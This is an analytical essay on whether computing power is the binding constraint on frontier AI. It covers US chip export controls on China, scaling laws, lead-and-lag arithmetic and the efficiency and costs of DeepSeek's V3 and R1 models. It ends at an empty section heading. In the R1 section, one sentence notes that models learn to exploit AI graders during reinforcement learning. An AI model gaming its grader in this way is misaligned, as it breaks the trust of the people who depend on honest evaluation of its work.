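# Whether compute remains the binding constraint on frontier AI when AGI is expected soon

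## Computing power, AI models and the US dispute over chip exports

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its best artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The policy rests on the assumption that computing power, or *compute*, limits how capable a developer's models can become. Supporters expect that a shortage of chips will make China reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at almost all cognitive work, late or not at all. Critics reply that better algorithms can do the same work on fewer chips, and they point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models upset stock markets in January 2025. A further argument is that once AGI arrives, the number of copies a state can run will matter more than the compute used to train the model.

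### Counting chips

An AI chip mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Engineers call these calculations floating-point operations (FLOP) and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The H100, released by the American company Nvidia in 2022, performs about a million billion (10^15) per second in the 16-bit number format usual for training. Published speeds for the same chip can differ by a factor of four, because it runs faster with less precise numbers and with a shortcut that skips zeros. That is why *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists the H100 at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

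The H100-equivalent is a common unit for adding up different chips. It counts any stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing performance. Nvidia's later H200 counts as one because it has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, has about a sixth of the H200's computing power, so 60,000 H20s equal about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running a model, which depends heavily on the fast memory the H20 kept.

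### From experiments to a running model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word.

Developers start work on a new model by training many small models to compare designs, mixtures of data and training methods, and they discard most of these models. This research compute is not included in the finished model's operation count. In pretraining, the developer feeds the chosen design trillions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every parameter so that the model would have predicted the tokens in that batch slightly better. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts problems that a computer can grade, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests, and training strengthens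 whatever led to good grades. The model has to write out every attempt, so much of the compute in this stage is used to run the model rather than adjust it. Training compute is the total used in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Running a model, whether in training or for customers, takes inference compute, and using more of it can also make the model more capable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its o1 model, released in September 2024, to reason step by step before answering. Its engineers showed that o1 performed better when it had more time to think. *Silent Saboteurs*, a review of US AI policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, treats this result as the start of a new way of building models.

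### What a given amount of compute buys

A rule of thumb gives the cost of pretraining: operations ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text thus needs

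6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

A thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would finish training in 17 days, and a thousand H20s at the same percentage would take a little over 100. After training, the model needs only the two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 for each token it reads or writes. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them N means these active parameters.

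Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens predicted, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.94, or about one in seven. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into the same tokens.

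Loss falls with scale in a regular way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the results to a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of it that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with D the penalty for too little text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Other researchers have since got somewhat different constants from the same data, so the example below is good for the shape of the curve and not for the third decimal. For the 70-billion-parameter model:

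L ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which by the rule above costs a hundred times the compute:

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The hundredfold increase in compute has halved the part of the loss that training can remove, and halving it again would take about another hundredfold increase. Both sides of the export dispute can find support in this. More compute reliably helps, but each further halving requires far more of it. Better model design or better data also changes the constants, so that a developer reaches the same loss with fewer operations.

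A loss of 1.81 does not show whether a model can repair a program or prove a theorem, so developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of capability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method from the scoring of school examinations. The method gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American developer Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025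 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, which developers can train models to do well on, and it does not include the cost of running a model.

### Why a government can control chips at all

Unlike algorithms, which can be shared in a paper or a file, advanced chips are physical objects made through a supply chain with very few firms at each step. Nvidia designs most of them; before 2023 it had at least 90% of the Chinese market, according to Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to Congress that April. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's designs. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from South Korea. American toolmakers such as Applied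 Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the remaining factory equipment.

The US can control foreign firms in this chain through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. But the controls have gaps. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes advanced chips on older machines by exposing each layer several times, which produces more defective chips and raises the cost of each good one. Rhodium Group noted in early 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service equipment already in Chinese factories. It also noted that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, had six months to build a stockpile because the press reported in advance that memory controls were coming. Even so, Chan considers the capacity to manufacture advanced chips China's main bottleneck in the near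 term.

### The rules since 2022

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. In October 2022 it put export controls on Nvidia's A100 and H100 and on equipment for making such chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia slowed the links between these chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained on the H800. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to both chips by setting limits based on total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has fewer working cores. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

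In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing of chip exports to the whole world. The United States and 18 partner countries would have been able to buy chips freely, most other countries would have faced caps on their total computing power, and licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also aimed to stop Chinese firms from renting chips in third countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

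The US halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August the administration added the condition that 15% of the proceeds go to the US government. By then Chinese regulators were raising security concerns about the chip.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS has judged applications case by case since 15 January 2026 instead of presuming denial. In the process it describes, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on entry and an independent laboratory checks that they stay within the permitted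 specifications.

For much of 2026, Beijing limited China's imports of Nvidia's H200 more tightly than Washington did. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported no sales by late February. Washington cleared about ten Chinese firms in May, but in July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler still spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. The United States had cleared them for up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped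 shipping, with some 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents significant compute to companies headquartered in China. It also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

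### Two ideas of winning

These reversals reflect a disagreement in Washington about what the competition with China is for. One camp defines winning as reaching AGI first. Harithas, setting out the reasoning of its planners, writes that the first country to get there is expected to found a "hundred-year dynasty". The plan is to widen the gap in compute by combining export controls with expansion at home. Harithas forecast that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. He does not think this lead is decisive, since China needs only enough chips in one place for one good laboratory, and he expects it to match training runs on 100,000 chips and perhaps on several hundred thousand. But if a single frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030, a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips will no longer be enough. In this view, controls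 can let some chips through and still work, as long as the compute needed to compete grows faster than China can obtain it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which is critical of the whole approach, calls the Diffusion Rule its fullest expression. The camp knows that controls push China to build its own chip industry, and in Rhodium Group's reading, US policymakers had come to accept this drawback.

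The other camp defines winning as market share, with the rest of the world building on the leading country's chips, models and standards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes the export of the full American "stack", from hardware to applications, to allied countries, and Kessler told Congress that the Diffusion Rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem. The camp argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers reliant on American products and brings in revenue, while a ban gives Huawei a captive market. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until the company announced his resignation in November 2026, lobbied for months for the H200 decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The camp can cite Chan's figure that Chinese-made chips took 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. It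 is hard to say how much of that shift the controls caused, because Beijing adopted the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began. Selling to China also requires a willing buyer, and the H200s in Hong Kong suggest there isn't one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November restriction, still repeats the commitment to global adoption of American technology.

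Much of the dispute depends on when AGI will arrive. If it is a few years off, a delay of a year or two could decide who has it first, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s comes too late to matter. If AGI is distant, or if its arrival settles less than supporters of denial believe, the same delay achieves little and the lost customers matter more. Chan told Congress that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered, but that Chinese policymakers are mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics. He would keep the controls on the most advanced chips and tools, and he expects them to slow China in the near term without stopping it. The case for denial requires both that AGI arrive soon and that compute be what Chinese laboratories lack and cannot replace.

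## What it means for compute to be the binding constraint

An input is a binding constraint if more of it would raise output while more of the other inputs would add little. Suppose a laboratory has electricity for 100,000 chips but owns only 60,000. Chips are the binding constraint, because the laboratory could do more work with more chips but not with more electricity. If it then adds 50,000 chips, 10,000 of them sit idle and electricity becomes the binding constraint.

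In this example, chips and power cannot replace each other at all. Other inputs often can to some degree. A laboratory short of chips, for instance, may hire researchers to find a training method that needs fewer operations. Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution. It is zero in the example above, and the closer it is to zero, the more a shortage of one input limits what the others can produce.

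An input can be necessary without being the binding constraint. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that talent, data and algorithms all matter but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". That is true, but it shows only that compute is necessary, since chips are just as useless to people who cannot train a model.

The largest cost also need not be the binding constraint. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, and infers that the company finds compute more important. But a firm that can buy both freely will shift its spending until an extra dollar is equally useful on either. At that point, 1% more compute helps about six times as much as 1% more labour, but it also costs six times as much. A firm under export controls may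 even spend little on chips despite a severe shortage, because nobody will sell it any.

Writers also use the term when several things are scarce at once. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and in the same article lists chip factories, packaging, memory, power generation and grid connections as bottlenecks. The two statements are compatible because these bottlenecks limit how much compute anyone can build. Rostoum expects electricity to hold back the United States, while China's problem is chips.

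Chhabra (2025) made a similar comparison when testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, naming energy, talent and compute as the critical resources and saying that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". If so, compute is the natural explanation for why Chinese models trail. But Anthropic's 2028 paper adds that Chinese laboratories also lack the revenue and capital to pay for frontier compute, and a laboratory that cannot afford more chips gains little from permission to buy them.

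The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also estimates that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together, these figures imply that American companies could buy about 6.4 times as much compute that year. Without the controls, they could still have bought four times as much, though Chinese companies might well have spent more if they could get cheaper and better chips.

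### Reaching AGI first, reaching it at all, using it widely

Whether compute is the binding constraint also depends on the goal. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how money buys computing operations and algorithms turn those operations into performance. As both steps become more efficient over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spender moves ahead again. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then 93% was no longer a goal for frontier developers.

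In this model, the developer with the most compute reaches each new capability first. A state that wants to be first therefore needs more compute than its rival, however efficient training becomes. If a state only wants to reach a capability eventually, a shortage of compute delays it, and stops it permanently only if training efficiency stops improving and the state's stock of chips stops growing.

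Wide use differs from training because every user needs inference compute every day. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can hold back a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A government can gather enough chips for one important model and still be unable to serve it to its factories, hospitals and army. Wide use also requires more than chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one to two years behind and putting them into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. If that works, manufacturing and regulation could limit the United States more than compute does.

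A lead in performance can also disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more compute barely improved accuracy, so latecomers caught up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. The case for denial depends on the assumption that AGI has no such ceiling, and that a better AGI would still beat a worse one.

### The case for denial

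The argument for keeping chips from China has four premises:

1. AGI is a few years away.
2. Until then, capability depends on physical compute, and nothing else can replace it.
3. Export controls cut the rival's compute before AGI arrives.
4. The resulting lag is strategically decisive.

The fullest statement of this view is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in January 2025 in response to DeepSeek's R1 model. He explains AI progress by three dynamics. The most basic is scaling, in which more training compute gives steadily better models. Another is "shifting the curve", a constant stream of ideas, large and small, that make training more effective or let it run better on the hardware (quoted in Willison 2025). In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he estimated that these ideas cut costs roughly fourfold per year. He argued that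 developers do not keep the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much that they spend more on the next one.

The remaining dynamic is that developers occasionally change what they scale up. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still used little compute, so Amodei saw a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could produce good reasoning models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved further up the scaling curve. On his account, DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what the trend predicted, and the only news was that a Chinese company had achieved them.

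The essay then forecasts that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to the extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If China could get millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with two powers holding such models. Otherwise it would be unipolar, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes the essay's argument that, because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

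Export controls can do this even if some chips get through. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were never designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that some smuggling was to be expected. A purchase of a million chips would be much harder to hide because it would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also gave a more modest reason for wanting a lead. If American developers were two years ahead, they could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead.

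Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was also leading the market while preparing to sell shares to the public. The essay, the Senate testimony and the 2028 paper all come from Anthropic, so their agreement is no extra evidence. Amodei has at least been consistent. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that when he called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, he still asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Nvidia has the opposite commercial interest, so the premises need checking regardless of who states them.

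The expected timeline has shifted a little. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the critical period would be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. Quartz quotes him as writing in 2026 that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and in a May 2026 paper, Anthropic expected "transformative" AI by 2028.

The argument requires that a rival's algorithms not be much better than the leader's. This is weaker than the premise that nothing can replace compute. Anthropic writes that better algorithms are "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". But a multiplier does substitute in the arithmetic sense, since a laboratory with a tenth of the chips and algorithms ten times as efficient has the same effective compute. The rival's algorithms might not be much better because ideas spread quickly, or because finding them takes a lot of research compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic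 Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is evidence against the second reason. It examines how many known techniques developers could still have discovered under various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It also predicts that US export controls will have little effect on a rival's algorithmic progress. Even if that is right, a rival that only keeps up in algorithms still trails by the gap in chips.

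The least developed premise is that a lag in AI would be decisive, although Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists it among the motives for the Biden-era controls. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead must be in, how large it must be and how long it must last, and how a slightly better model becomes military superiority. Amodei's answer is that AI will speed up the development of better AI. This claim about research can be tested, but it is little help in estimating how quickly a state can turn intelligence into power.

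A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that China and several others could steal the first such models almost at once. Theft would make their lag in training irrelevant, though they would still need chips to run the models. A policy of denying them chips could therefore still work, but only by limiting their inference compute.

### From a gap in compute to a lag in time

Suppose two developers have equally good algorithms, the leader has R times as much compute, and the effective compute of both (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor g each year. To reach the leader's present level, the follower must multiply its own effective compute by R. In t years it multiplies it by g^t. The lag is therefore the t at which g^t = R, or

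lag in years = log R / log g

With a tenfold gap and tenfold yearly growth, the lag is 12 months. With thirtyfold growth it is log 10 / log 30 ≈ 0.68 years, or about 8 months. The table gives the lag in months for other cases.

| Compute gap | 4× growth a year | 10× growth a year | 30× growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5× | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 10× | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 100× | 40 | 24 | 16 |

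Amodei's figure of a fourfold yearly fall in cost corresponds to the 4× column if nobody adds chips. If developers also use 2.5 times as much compute each year, the combined yearly growth is tenfold.

The formula can be used to check claims about leads. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which is right if effective compute grows about three- to tenfold a year, and too long if it grows faster. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. That advantage amounts to a lead of 12 or 13 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and under nine months if it grows thirtyfold. A two-year lead would require a hundredfold advantage even at tenfold growth. To make up the difference, Anthropic counts on the gap continuing to widen and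 on an end to distillation, the training of models on a stronger model's outputs.

The formula's result depends on whether it compares countries or their leading projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US has 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15%. At tenfold annual growth, that fivefold gap amounts to a lag of eight months. Yet the AI Futures Project forecasts a lag of only three to six months through 2028. In its scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while American chips stay spread over many companies, the largest of which has 15 to 20% of the world's compute. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and the formula gives a lag of two to four months.

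Measured lags are similar. In a comparison that includes models from December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. A seven-month lag corresponds to about a fourfold gap in compute if growth is tenfold a year, and a sevenfold gap if it is thirtyfold. This is a weak test of the formula, because a follower that copies the leader will trail by less than one would expect from its chips alone.

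Faster progress shortens the follower's lag in time but leaves the gap in capability unchanged. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always has a tenth of its effective compute, whether effective compute grows tenfold or thirtyfold a year. The lag in time matters for building factories, fielding weapons or testing a system for safety, because a leader can do less of this work in eight months than in 12. In a direct contest, such as one side's AI attacking computers that the other side's AI defends, the capability gap matters. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about zero-sum competition, in which a small advantage can bring most of the reward.

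This creates some tension within the case for denial. The rapid progress that makes AGI seem near also shortens the lead that a given chip gap provides. Amodei's hope of a durable advantage depends on the leader growing faster than the follower, but the formula assumes they grow at the same rate. Suppose the leader reaches AGI with a tenfold gap, and AGI then raises its own growth from ten to 30 times a year. The follower, still growing tenfold, reaches AGI 12 months later, when the leader is 30 times ahead. If the follower's growth then also rises to 30 times a year, the gap stays at 30 times and the lag at 12 months. Had both sped up when the leader reached AGI, the lag would have shrunk to eight months.

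### What short timelines do to the argument

If AGI is close, China has little time to build a chip industry of its own. Amodei accepts Nvidia's argument that Chinese chipmakers will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but told ChinaTalk that on the timescale of AI this is "almost irrelevant". The AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive acceleration comes only in the 2030s. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that performance gaps created by export controls last long, which also weakens the case for controls if timelines are long.

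Some critics argue that if AGI is close, it is too late for chip policy to matter. A new chip factory takes years to build, and TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about five from announcement to production. The chips that decide a contest in 2028 will therefore come from factories that already exist or are well under way. These critics also argue that if AI instead develops gradually, chip policy is beside the point, because chips and models will spread to wherever people pay most for them, and the countries that make the best use of AI will gain most.

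Defenders of controls reply that this treats two policies with very different delays as one. A laboratory needs perhaps six to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another six to 18 to develop a model on them. A ban on finished chips should therefore affect a rival's models after one to two and a half years, and the number of users it can serve sooner than that. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer. The United States and its allies have kept the most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019, and the effect on SMIC's chips was visible by about 2023. On these estimates, equipment controls adopted in 2025 would affect Chinese models around 2030.

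The reply is convincing for finished chips. A decision at the end of 2026 to sell or withhold them would affect Chinese models between late 2027 and mid-2029, within the period that Amodei and the AI Futures Project consider critical. The reply is much less convincing for new equipment controls, which would not affect models until after 2030. On short timelines, only the equipment controls already in place matter, and the remaining question is whether to keep selling chips. Loosening the rules would also affect models about as fast as tightening them.

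The number of chips AGI takes matters as well as its date. Amodei expected a single model to take millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. Harithas, in his essay for CSIS, puts that point at 2030 and thinks China may well keep up until then. Denying China chips is most likely to work if AGI comes soon and takes millions of them. If better algorithms have cut the number to a few hundred thousand by then, China may already be able to collect enough.

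## What DeepSeek's efficiency gains were and what they show

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the main counterexample to the premise that nothing can replace compute. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason step by step. DeepSeek published unusually detailed reports on both, so outsiders can work out the source and size of the savings.

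### How V3 saved compute

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3, every token uses all the parameters. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, in which DeepSeek split the feed-forward part of 58 layers into 256 small networks, called experts, and added one shared expert that every token uses. A small router scores the 256 experts for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the operations per token that a dense model of the same size would.

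This only works if tokens are spread fairly evenly across the experts. If too many go to one expert, the chips that hold it fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty in training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bonus to each expert's score. After each training step, the bonus falls if the expert received too many tokens and rises if it received too few. The bonus affects which experts run but not how much their outputs count.

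*Multi-head latent attention* saves memory. To avoid repeating work, a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. V3 has 128 attention heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens in its own way. If each head had its own key and value of 128 numbers each, the model would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token and layer. V3 compresses these to 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values, and stores 64 more to keep track of the token's position. For a text of 128,000 tokens, with 16 bits per number, this cuts the memory needed from about 500 gigabytes to nine. But many developers already save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. With eight such groups, the model would need about 32 gigabytes, so V3's saving over common practice is roughly three- or fourfold.

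The compression requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that attention in V3 takes as many operations as the parameters do once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. So although the method makes V3 cheaper to run on long texts, it does little to cut the cost of pretraining.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16 bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so a single very large number in a list can force the small ones to round to zero. To deal with this, DeepSeek gave every group of 128 numbers its own scale. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total, after every 128 products, to a part of the chip that adds with 32 bits. The most sensitive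 parts of the model stayed at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. On the scaling law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, making up even the full 0.25% would take only about 14% more training compute, while 8-bit arithmetic is up to twice as fast.

The H800 computes as fast as the H100, but its slower links are a problem for a mixture of experts, because each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Epoch AI estimates that just sending tokens to their experts would have taken 11 days if all the traffic had used the slower network between servers. The return trips and the traffic for adjusting the parameters could have brought the total above the 55 days that the whole run took.

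DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers. A token crosses the network once per server, at 50 gigabytes a second, and then spreads to the right chips over internal links about three times as fast. A schedule called DualPipe makes the chips compute on one batch of data while another is in transit. To manage this traffic, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip and programmed them with low-level instructions, in direct response to the 2022 export rules.

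### Reinforcement learning in R1

To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek used an algorithm it had developed earlier, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network alongside the model to predict how well an answer will score, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the group's average score serves as the yardstick:

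A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the score of one answer, and A, the advantage, sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose four of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a strong base model, which is why Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty in making R1 was in building V3.

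According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used simple rules to grade answers in mathematics and programming. It didn't use an AI model as the grader because models learn to exploit such graders, and retraining the grader takes more compute. The score of an experimental version called R1-Zero on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 itself also learned from several thousand example solutions in readable prose and went through further rounds of training.

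### The $5.6 million

The rule of thumb for pretraining, applied to V3's active parameters and its 14.8 trillion tokens, gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek reports that this took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The well-known price of about $5.6 million is V3's chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The table also includes R1. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1.

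| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| *V3 in total* | *2,788,000* | *$5.58 million* |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1, including its training data | 46,000 | $0.09 million |
| *V3 and R1 together* | *2,935,000* | *$5.87 million* |

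Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated these figures, as many people suspected in early 2025. The reported hours imply that each chip did about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, which Epoch puts at 23% of its 8-bit speed. That is low, so if anything the run took longer than one would expect. The same rate is about 35% of the H800's 16-bit speed, which would be ordinary for a 16-bit run, so communication between chips probably cancelled much of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. The rental price is also reasonable. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour per chip, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

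Before DeepSeek published R1's cost, Epoch estimated it at $1 million, more than three times the actual figure. Epoch assumed 65,536 answers per training step, which it noted was its biggest uncertainty, but DeepSeek used 512. If an answer averaged 10,000 tokens, R1-Zero took about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fortieth of Epoch's estimate, but still used about a fifth of the chip-hours that Epoch's figure implies. The chips must have run far below their rated speed, as they tend to when a model is generating text rather than processing input. Operation counts can therefore badly understate how many chips reinforcement learning occupies.

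The $5.6 million figure for V3 omits costs much larger than any error in it. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes failed runs, salaries and the purchase of the cluster. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the 2,048 H800s alone would cost some $60 million. Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of research and development compute at three companies with known spending, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek resembled them, its research compute cost more than V3's final training run. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, compares V3's cost with the billions OpenAI had raised by the time it released GPT-4, but notes an analysis by the researcher Nathan Lambert that puts V3's full cost much higher. A fair comparison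 would be between two training runs or two companies' budgets.

### What V3 and R1 say about chips

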